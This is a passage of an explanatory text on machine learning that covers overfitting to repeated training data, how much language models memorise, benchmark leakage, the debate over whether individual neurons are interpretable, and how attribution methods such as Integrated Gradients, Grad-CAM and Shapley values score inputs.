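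The Chinchilla law has no repetition penalty, so it predicts that the smallest model will perform best. The model that the new law predicted would perform best also had the lowest perplexity in two further tests with 500 million tokens.

The simple one-constant penalty would not have led to the same choice. With computation fixed, more parameters mean proportionally fewer epochs, so the product R × N hardly changes, and all three models would receive a penalty between 0.26 and 0.28. The simple formula helps show what drives overfitting, but the advice to train a larger model for fewer epochs depends on the penalty growing faster, as it does in the fuller formula. Lovelace and colleagues could not confirm that their constants hold for the much larger models in commercial use. The type of network also matters. Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity reports that mixture-of-experts models, which send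 each token through only some of their parts, overfit more to repeated data.

### Stronger weight decay, ensembles and distillation

Raising the weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. Switching to more carefully filtered text changed P by only 5%.

However, strong decay raised the floor E from 1.84 to 2.05, and for models trained on their text only once, it gave a worse loss at every compute budget Lovelace and colleagues tried. It helps when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. With 250 million unique tokens and standard decay, doubling the computation made the perplexity slightly worse, from 22.91 to 23.13, even though the researchers had used the law to choose the best model size and number of epochs for each budget. With strong decay, the same doubling improved the perplexity from 21.66 to 20.34.

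Kim and colleagues had already found that the usual weight decay was far too weak for repeated text. With 200 million tokens, the best value was 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the standard value, for models of 600 million and 1.4 billion. At the standard value, the 1.4-billion model did worse than the 600-million one. With tuned decay, larger models were consistently better, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model.

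Ensembles did even better. Three models of 300 million parameters each, averaged together, beat the projected loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues mention a possible reason from earlier theoretical work, that a single network tends to learn one of several useful features in the data, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Large ensembles worked best when their members were more overfitted than the best single model, with half the weight decay and twice the epochs. This makes sense if averaging removes much of the variance. The projected loss for infinitely many infinitely large models was 3.17, though this figure rests on one extrapolation built on another. The standard method would need about five times as much text to match it. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times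 as much text.

Running eight models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so they also tried distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of teacher models. Eight models of 300 million parameters each generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the eight together, so it kept 83% of the gain from using eight models. Distillation worked even with one teacher no larger than its student, provided that the mixture included real text. With the total amount of training held equal, the teacher's loss was 3.71, and the student's was 3.44 with real text and 4.07 without it.

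Not all of these remedies work in every kind of training. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text, ensembles helped but weight decay did not.

### How much a language model can memorise

A model can recite a sentence because it stored the sentence or because the sentence is easy to guess from knowledge of the language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, distinguish these cases by treating memorisation as compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a suitable code can store the text in about −log₂(p) bits for anyone who has the model, so text that the model predicts better takes fewer bits to store.

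Morris and colleagues first trained models on random sequences, in which no token can be predicted from the others. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole sequence carried 704. If a trained model shortens the code for a sequence to 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604. The researchers added up these savings over increasingly large datasets. The total rose until it reached a ceiling, the model's capacity, and adding more data did not raise it further. Across models of different sizes, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 of the random sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find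 the best way to store the data.

Memorisation of real text can be measured by comparing the model with a reference model trained on far more data. Only the bits that the model saves beyond the reference count as memorisation. If the reference encodes a sentence in 90 bits and the model encodes it in 40, the sentence contributes 50 bits.

A model can store a dataset example by example if the dataset fits within the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that test loss rose as the dataset grew towards that capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. This is double descent again, with the dataset growing instead of the model. They suggest that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common.

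The capacity figure also helps explain why repetition was so risky in the experiment with 250 million tokens. At the loss measured there, each token carries about 4.5 bits, so the whole collection contains roughly 1.1 billion bits. A model with 700 million parameters could store about 2.5 billion bits, more than twice as much. Large commercial models usually have far more training text than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one 2,000th of that text.

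That ratio concerns the average passage. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their data, so their results do not rule out a large model memorising a text that appears many times in its training data.

### Overfitting to the test

All these measurements assume that the test examples are new to the model and have not influenced the developer's choices. Reusing a test to choose among models gradually undermines the second assumption, because the model with the highest score is partly lucky. If fifty models would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and their luck is independent, the best of them will score nearly 83% on a test of 1,000 questions.

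The first condition fails when test questions get into the training data. Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, are often public, so developers who collect text from the web can pick up the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four public base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models continued with other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of these were in the input. One output reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original. The experimenters counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. They recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks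 with no credit for leaked questions. HumanEval, in the table, is a set of programming problems.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The leak itself is hard to dispute, since a model would not guess hundreds of questions word for word. But the new ranking doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the adjusted score counts every leaked question as a failure, and a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, ERNIE leaked 85.4% of the questions, and its score dropped from 98.6 to 14.2. It must therefore have answered about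 97% of the remaining questions correctly. Either the model is good at such questions or it had memorised more of them than it wrote out, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish these possibilities. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the general problem that the more a test has leaked, the less its total score reveals about a model's ability.

The obvious remedy is to write new questions, though altering old ones takes less work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats a comparison on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed. Kimi-K3.1-Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops could be due to the models' familiarity with the originals or to the altered tasks being harder. Separating these explanations would require testing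 a model known to have seen neither version.

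## Why is a trained network hard to understand?

Anyone with a copy of a network can look up every weight and calculate exactly what the network will answer for a given picture. But the weights don't provide a description that is both short enough for a person to keep in mind and accurate enough to predict how the network will treat a new kind of input and what would change its answer.

A useful description of a trained network has to use units larger than single weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's constant and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so a weight of 0.8 is neither large nor small in itself. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways.

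### Too many linear pieces to list

A ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero. As long as the same neurons stay on, the whole network just multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds them up, as a linear regression does. But different inputs switch on different neurons. Here is a network with one input and three neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

| Range of x | Neurons switched on | f(x) |
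|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | First | x |
| 1 to 2 | First and second | 2 − x |
| Above 2 | All three | 0 |

The graph is flat except for one peak at x = 1, and the four rows of the table describe the network completely.

Such a table soon becomes too long to write. With two inputs, each neuron switches between off and on at a straight line across a plane. Three lines cut the plane into at most 7 regions, and 100 lines into at most 5,051. With the 784 inputs of a small picture, a first layer of 100 neurons can have a separate region for every combination of on and off, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) regions, each with its own 784 coefficients.

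Adding layers multiplies the number of linear pieces. The function t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½) needs two neurons, and between 0 and 1 it rises to a single peak and then falls. Feeding its output into a second copy produces a graph with two peaks, and a third copy produces four. Twenty copies use forty neurons and produce more than a million linear pieces.

A function with a huge number of pieces can still be understandable. For example, "a zigzag with 524,288 equal teeth" fully describes the function that the forty-neuron network computes. Nobody arranged the pieces of an image classifier so regularly, but they may follow some pattern that a person could put into words.

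The pieces are also useful one at a time. For a single picture, a developer can calculate the coefficients that apply in its region, and some of the methods in the next section begin there. In the patch network, the coefficients of the corner pixels might stand out. They hold only within that region, though, and painting over the patch may move the picture into another one with different coefficients. (Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU and have no exact linear pieces, but listing their behaviour case by case is just as hopeless.)

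### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) therefore concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". If one neuron fired only for whiskers and another only for wheels, a person could explain in ordinary words how the network processes a picture.

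The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more internal features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An internal feature is something the network represents inside itself, often as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features: cats, cars and printed text. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

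- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- text = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 and the second is that of neuron 2. When several features are present, their pairs add together. A later neuron detects a cat by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers for "cat" and adding the results. For a picture containing only a cat, this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The same calculation with the numbers for "car" gives an interference of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although there is no car.

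| Present in the picture | Neurons 1 and 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Text reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and text | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers that feature without error. When two are active, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

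The arrangement is worthwhile if the features seldom occur together. If each of three features is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the pictures with any feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each is present in half the pictures. Larger layers also have much more room for features. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01, so a layer of 10,000 neurons can hold far more than 10,000 features with little interference between any two.

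Sharing neurons in this way makes each one harder to interpret. Neuron 1 has the value −0.5 for both cars and printed text, and someone studying only that neuron would look in vain for what the two have in common. They share a value only because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

Superposition occurs in small artificial networks, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of it in real language models, alongside neurons with a single meaning. But neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. One is that the features don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 then responds equally to both, although the two directions are perpendicular and don't interfere.

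*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives evidence of this milder problem in AlexNet, an older image network. The principal components of AlexNet's activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than its neurons did. A layer never has more principal components than neurons, so the components can't separate features that outnumber the neurons. Their advantage suggests that AlexNet spreads information across neurons, whether or not it also stores more features than it has neurons.

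A change of axes is enough to recover features that are merely rotated, but superposition requires a method that can list more features than there are neurons. For several years, many researchers trained a second network for this purpose, called a sparse autoencoder, which a later section describes.

### Many models fit the same data

A person who could read one network perfectly would still not know what another network, trained on the same data to the same accuracy, relied on. The data rarely single out one model. Suppose a dataset has two input features, x₁ and x₂, that happen to be equal in every example, and the right answer is always twice their value. All of these models fit it without error:

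| Model | Error on the data | Prediction when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 100x₁ − 98x₂ | 0 | 100 |

The set of different models that perform about equally well on the same data is the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing. Formally, for a class of models with lowest achievable loss L* and a tolerance ε, it contains every model f in the class with

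L(f) ≤ L* + ε

If the lowest error any network can reach on the cat and dog pictures is 5%, and we accept any network within one percentage point of that, then we accept both the patch network, at 5%, and the network that recognises the animal, at 6%.

This defeats a natural way of making sense of a network, which is to reason from how well it works to how it must work. A developer can't safely carry an explanation over from last month's version either, since retraining from different random weights may produce another member of the set. (How much rankings of input features vary across equally good models is a matter for the section on testing explanations.)

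This also connects the interpretability problem to overfitting. More data from the same source helps rule out models that have memorised their examples, but it can't distinguish a model that computes 2x₁ from one that computes 2x₂ if the two features are equal throughout the source. Distinguishing them requires examples in which the features differ.

Regularisation selects one of the models that fit the data, but it doesn't determine which model is right. For this dataset, weight decay selects x₁ + x₂ from the linear models that fit, because its squared weights add up to 2, compared with 4 for either model that uses a single feature. If x₁ is the intended cue and x₂ is a shortcut, half of the selected model's output comes from the shortcut.

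### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the early work on polysemantic neurons, withdrew that work's explanation. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for Inception v1 and that researchers can study most neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire and earlier studied neurons at OpenAI, calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

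Cammarata supports his case partly by re-examining the old examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. The other famous example was a circuit, a group of connected neurons that together carry out one computation. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah found it in 2019 and supposed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that form.

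When he and others first studied Inception v1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He later retrained the network with improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network would pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, the neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This is his best evidence, because the two explanations predict different results. However, it comes from one family of image networks and depends on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

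He proposes that in language models, most of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses grow out of one another during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Neurons in many current language models can activate negatively as well as positively, and Cammarata counts each sign separately as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4% or so. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much either has improved.

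*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts for every token raised the loss by 2.9%.

In Lovelace and colleagues' test with 250 million tokens, the worst of the three models had a loss only about 3% above the best. For a model with a loss of 2, a 3% increase would raise the loss to 2.06 and perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8. That is a small increase for switching off so much, though not a trivial one.

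The result is evidence against one version of superposition, in which each feature is spread thinly over thousands of neurons. In that case, the weak activations would carry a lot of information, and silencing them should seriously harm the network's performance. But the result doesn't rule out a version in which each rare feature uses a small, arbitrary set of neurons that also represent unrelated features. The network's activations would then be sparse, but its individual neurons would still be uninterpretable.

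So the written descriptions matter more. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in plain language. One of the descriptions concerns a neuron that fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about the very rich. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
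- They silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.
- They used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy alternative. A passage about inequality differs from a random passage in many ways, so a vague description would often be enough to tell them apart. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 1,000 passages, it would pick about 51, only one of them correctly. The 73% is harder to achieve with a vague description, since the simulated values have to replace the neuron's activations inside the model, token by token, but it applies only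 to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In January 2026, before Goodfire returned to neurons, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. This removes one reason for preferring sparse autoencoders, at least in the models tested.

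### From one neuron to a whole network

Several researchers objected less to the findings than to the conclusion that networks are therefore easy to understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* paraphrases Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as finding the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata himself has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

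*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides the best numbers on how much work remains. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were dense (without experts) and six were mixtures of experts. It reversed the Goodfire test by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model had to keep for each token.

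| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rose, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. If each of the 286,000 neurons needed in the largest model had a perfect fifteen-word description, a full account of one token would take more than four million words.

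Answering a narrow question, such as whether a model used a patient's postcode, doesn't require a full account of the network, and a few hundred neurons might be enough. Still, needing that many shows that a network can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are easy to interpret. This is not a reason to return to sparse autoencoders if Arora and colleagues are right that these are no sparser than neurons.

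inneratom-ai also qualified the 92.2%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method in place of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet made that check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

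### What counts as one job

None of these counts tests the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. That share depends on whether a job is defined by what makes a neuron fire or by the effect the neuron then has.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's Fellows programme, looked at the second by examining three objections to studying neurons. One objection is that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs, but they found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Another is that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, but they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The last is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing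 many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, making the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

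The architecture favours tidy results when researchers study a neuron's output. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the model's running state, multiplied by its activation, so it can't push in one direction for software and in an unrelated one for scripture. Since the architecture guarantees a single direction, the real finding is whether that direction means something to a person. Even then, a description such as "it adds John" covers the neuron's effect but not when it will fire.

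Cammarata acknowledges that his own figure depends on such choices, including how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it and whether he counts closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones also include voyages in general and steam engines. A tool attributed unrelated functions to this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. He thinks the exact percentage matters little and the reason why things share a neuron matters much more.

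That is true if the question is whether superposition occurs. But a common origin helps someone predict a network's behaviour only if it lets her guess the next branch. She might guess "do it yourself" if she knew that a neuron detects "diy", but not if she knew only that it detects "iy". She would need a list of the branches, whether they count as one job or three.

The loss after silencing, the number of neurons needed and the success of the simulations can be measured without deciding what counts as one job, but they depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron is a small model fitted to examples, so it can overfit in the same two senses as a network. If a neuron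 has a rare second job that never comes up in ordinary text, testing it on more ordinary text will not reveal that job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90%, and the result will depend on the text it uses and its rule for what counts as one job.

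## How do methods that score the inputs work?

A developer who wants to know why the patch network called one picture a cat may only need to know which parts of the picture mattered, not what every neuron does. Attribution methods give each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's age, a score for its contribution to one output. "Contribution" can be defined in more than one way, so two methods can give the same pixel different scores without either being wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as which input a method uses for comparison.

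A function with two inputs is enough to show the problem:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

This is a single ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1. We can read x₁ as a shop's income, x₂ as its costs and f as its taxable profit, where a loss counts as zero. If the shop has an income of 3 and costs of 1, its taxable profit is 2. How much of that comes from the income, and how much from the costs?

### Gradients

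The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when feature i rises slightly and the others stay the same. At (3, 1) the neuron is on, so f is x₁ − x₂ and the gradient is (1, −1). A small increase in income raises the profit by the same amount, and a small increase in cost lowers the profit by the same amount.

In a ReLU network, these slopes are the coefficients of the linear piece that contains the input. A computer finds all of them in one backward pass through the network, much as in training, but it calculates slopes for the inputs instead of the weights. For a picture, developers usually display the size of each pixel's slope as a "saliency map".

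The user has to choose whether to explain a class's score or its probability. A classifier computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities, and this conversion flattens out near 0% and 100%. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the scores. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. A developer who compared probability gradients across pictures might therefore conclude that the patch matters least in the pictures where the network's confidence is highest.

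The same flattening can happen inside a network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the only input gets no credit for the output, although setting it to 0 would bring the output down to 0. This is known as saturation. The gradient is correct that a small change in x would make no difference. It just doesn't explain why the output is 1 instead of 0.

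In deep networks, gradients can also differ sharply between two nearly identical pictures. A method called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of a picture, each with random noise added. The user has to choose how much noise to add.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Explaining why the output is 1 instead of 0 requires something to compare the input with. Sundararajan and colleagues call this reference input the baseline. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average slope by the total change in that feature:

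IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and x changes by 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line to the shop's inputs, (3, 1), passes through points such as (1.5, 0.5). Income exceeds costs at every point after the baseline, so the slope is always 1 for income and −1 for costs. Income scores 3 × 1 = 3, and costs score 1 × (−1) = −1.

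The two scores add up to 2, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. The scores always add up to this difference, because adding up all the small changes along a line gives the total change. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, usually 20 to 300. If the scores don't add up to roughly the right total, the sum needs more points.

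The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose we compare the shop with one that has no income and costs of 2. On the way from (0, 2) to (3, 1), income exceeds costs only after the halfway point, so each average slope is half its previous size. Income now scores 3 × ½ = 1.5, and costs score (1 − 2) × (−½) = 0.5. The score for costs has changed from negative to positive because costs of 1 are worse than no costs but better than costs of 2. This also happens in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which changing the baseline from all zeros to an average input could reverse the signs of most features' scores.

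Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black picture. But a pixel that is already black is the same in the baseline and the input, so its score is zero however much the network relies on it. If the patches in the cat and dog pictures had been black and white instead of red and blue, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would have given the black patch a score of zero. Sarpong and Commey consider the all-zero baseline almost always wrong for pictures and prefer a blurred copy or an average picture. Another option is to use many training pictures as baselines and average the scores.

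Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. A curved path would give the same total but could divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four replacements. These results support the method once someone has chosen a baseline, but they don't help with choosing one.

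### Heat maps for pictures

Scores for single pixels are often too speckled to read, and a person looking at a picture usually wants to know about regions. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, produces a coarse heat map for one class that the user chooses. It works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture. Each detector's activations form a grid, called a feature map, that records where it responded. The method has two steps:

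αₖ = average over all grid cells of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ

heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Aₖ is the feature map of detector k, and αₖ measures how much that detector raises the score of the chosen class. Suppose a whisker detector has an activation of 4 in one cell and a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 6 in another cell and a weight of −0.3. The heat map shows 4 × 0.5 = 2 at the whiskers. At the ear, the result is 6 × (−0.3) = −1.8, which the method replaces with 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want only the regions that support the chosen class, and their maps located objects less well without this step.

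The user also chooses the layer, normally the last convolutional one, where detectors respond to parts of objects and the grid still records their position. In VGG, an older image network, that grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a square about 16 pixels on each side in a picture 224 pixels wide. A small patch in the corner would blur into its surroundings.

Another problem is that averaging treats a detector as equally important everywhere. Suppose the patch network has a detector for red, and the rest of the network uses its activation only in the corner. The averaged weight is still positive, so if the cat wears a red collar, Grad-CAM highlights the collar too, even though the rest of the network doesn't use the detector's activation there. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each cell's activation by that cell's own gradient.

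Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it passes back the output itself. In its basic form, it divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. Income contributed 3 and costs −1 to a sum of 2, so the scores for the shop are again 3 and −1. The user chooses the rule for dividing and often uses different rules for different layers. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores, because the scores depend on the intermediate steps.

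### Shapley values

Integrated Gradients changes all the features together. Shapley values come from changing them one at a time. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a model, the "members" are the n input features. We add them in some order, record how much the output changes as each one arrives, and average over every possible order:

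φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is any group of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order of the features.

The formula doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, an absent feature takes its baseline value. For the shop, with a baseline of (0, 0), there are two orders:

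| Order | Change due to income | Change due to costs |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then costs | from 0 to 3: +3 | from 3 to 2: −1 |
| Costs, then income | from 0 to 2: +2 | from 0 to 0: 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

When costs come first, there is no income for them to reduce, so they make no difference. We now have three different pairs of scores for the same shop:

| Method | Income | Costs | Question |
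|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | How fast would profit change if one of them rose slightly? |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | −1 | How much would each add if both grew from zero in proportion? |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | −0.5 | How much would each add, on average, if they jumped from zero one after the other? |

All three are correct. A shopkeeper considering spending slightly more needs the gradient, and it would be a mistake to read the 3 to mean that one more unit of income adds three units of profit. The other two methods divide the whole profit of 2, and they disagree only because costs have no effect when they are added before income.

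It is hard to say which division is better. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it stays the smaller number as both inputs rise proportionally from zero. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. The researchers call a preference for one result "somewhat subjective", even though Integrated Gradients is their own method.

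People often defend Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. No other way of sharing the total gives zero to features that never matter, treats interchangeable features equally, and adds up properly when two models are added together. Integrated Gradients has close counterparts of all these properties, though. The theorem doesn't exclude it, because the theorem covers only methods that use outputs with each feature fully present or fully absent, and Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between. (A later section covers theorems about what no attribution method can do.)

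You can't tell from any of the three pairs of scores that costs stop mattering once they exceed income. In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) argue that a single score per feature always loses this kind of information. They instead compute four numbers for each feature: the average size of its slope, how much the slope varies between inputs, how curved the feature's effect is, and how much that effect depends on other features. The four numbers are more informative but take more effort to read, especially with hundreds of features.

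### LIME and SHAP

LIME needs only a model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. For a picture, the procedure is:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and run the network on all of them.
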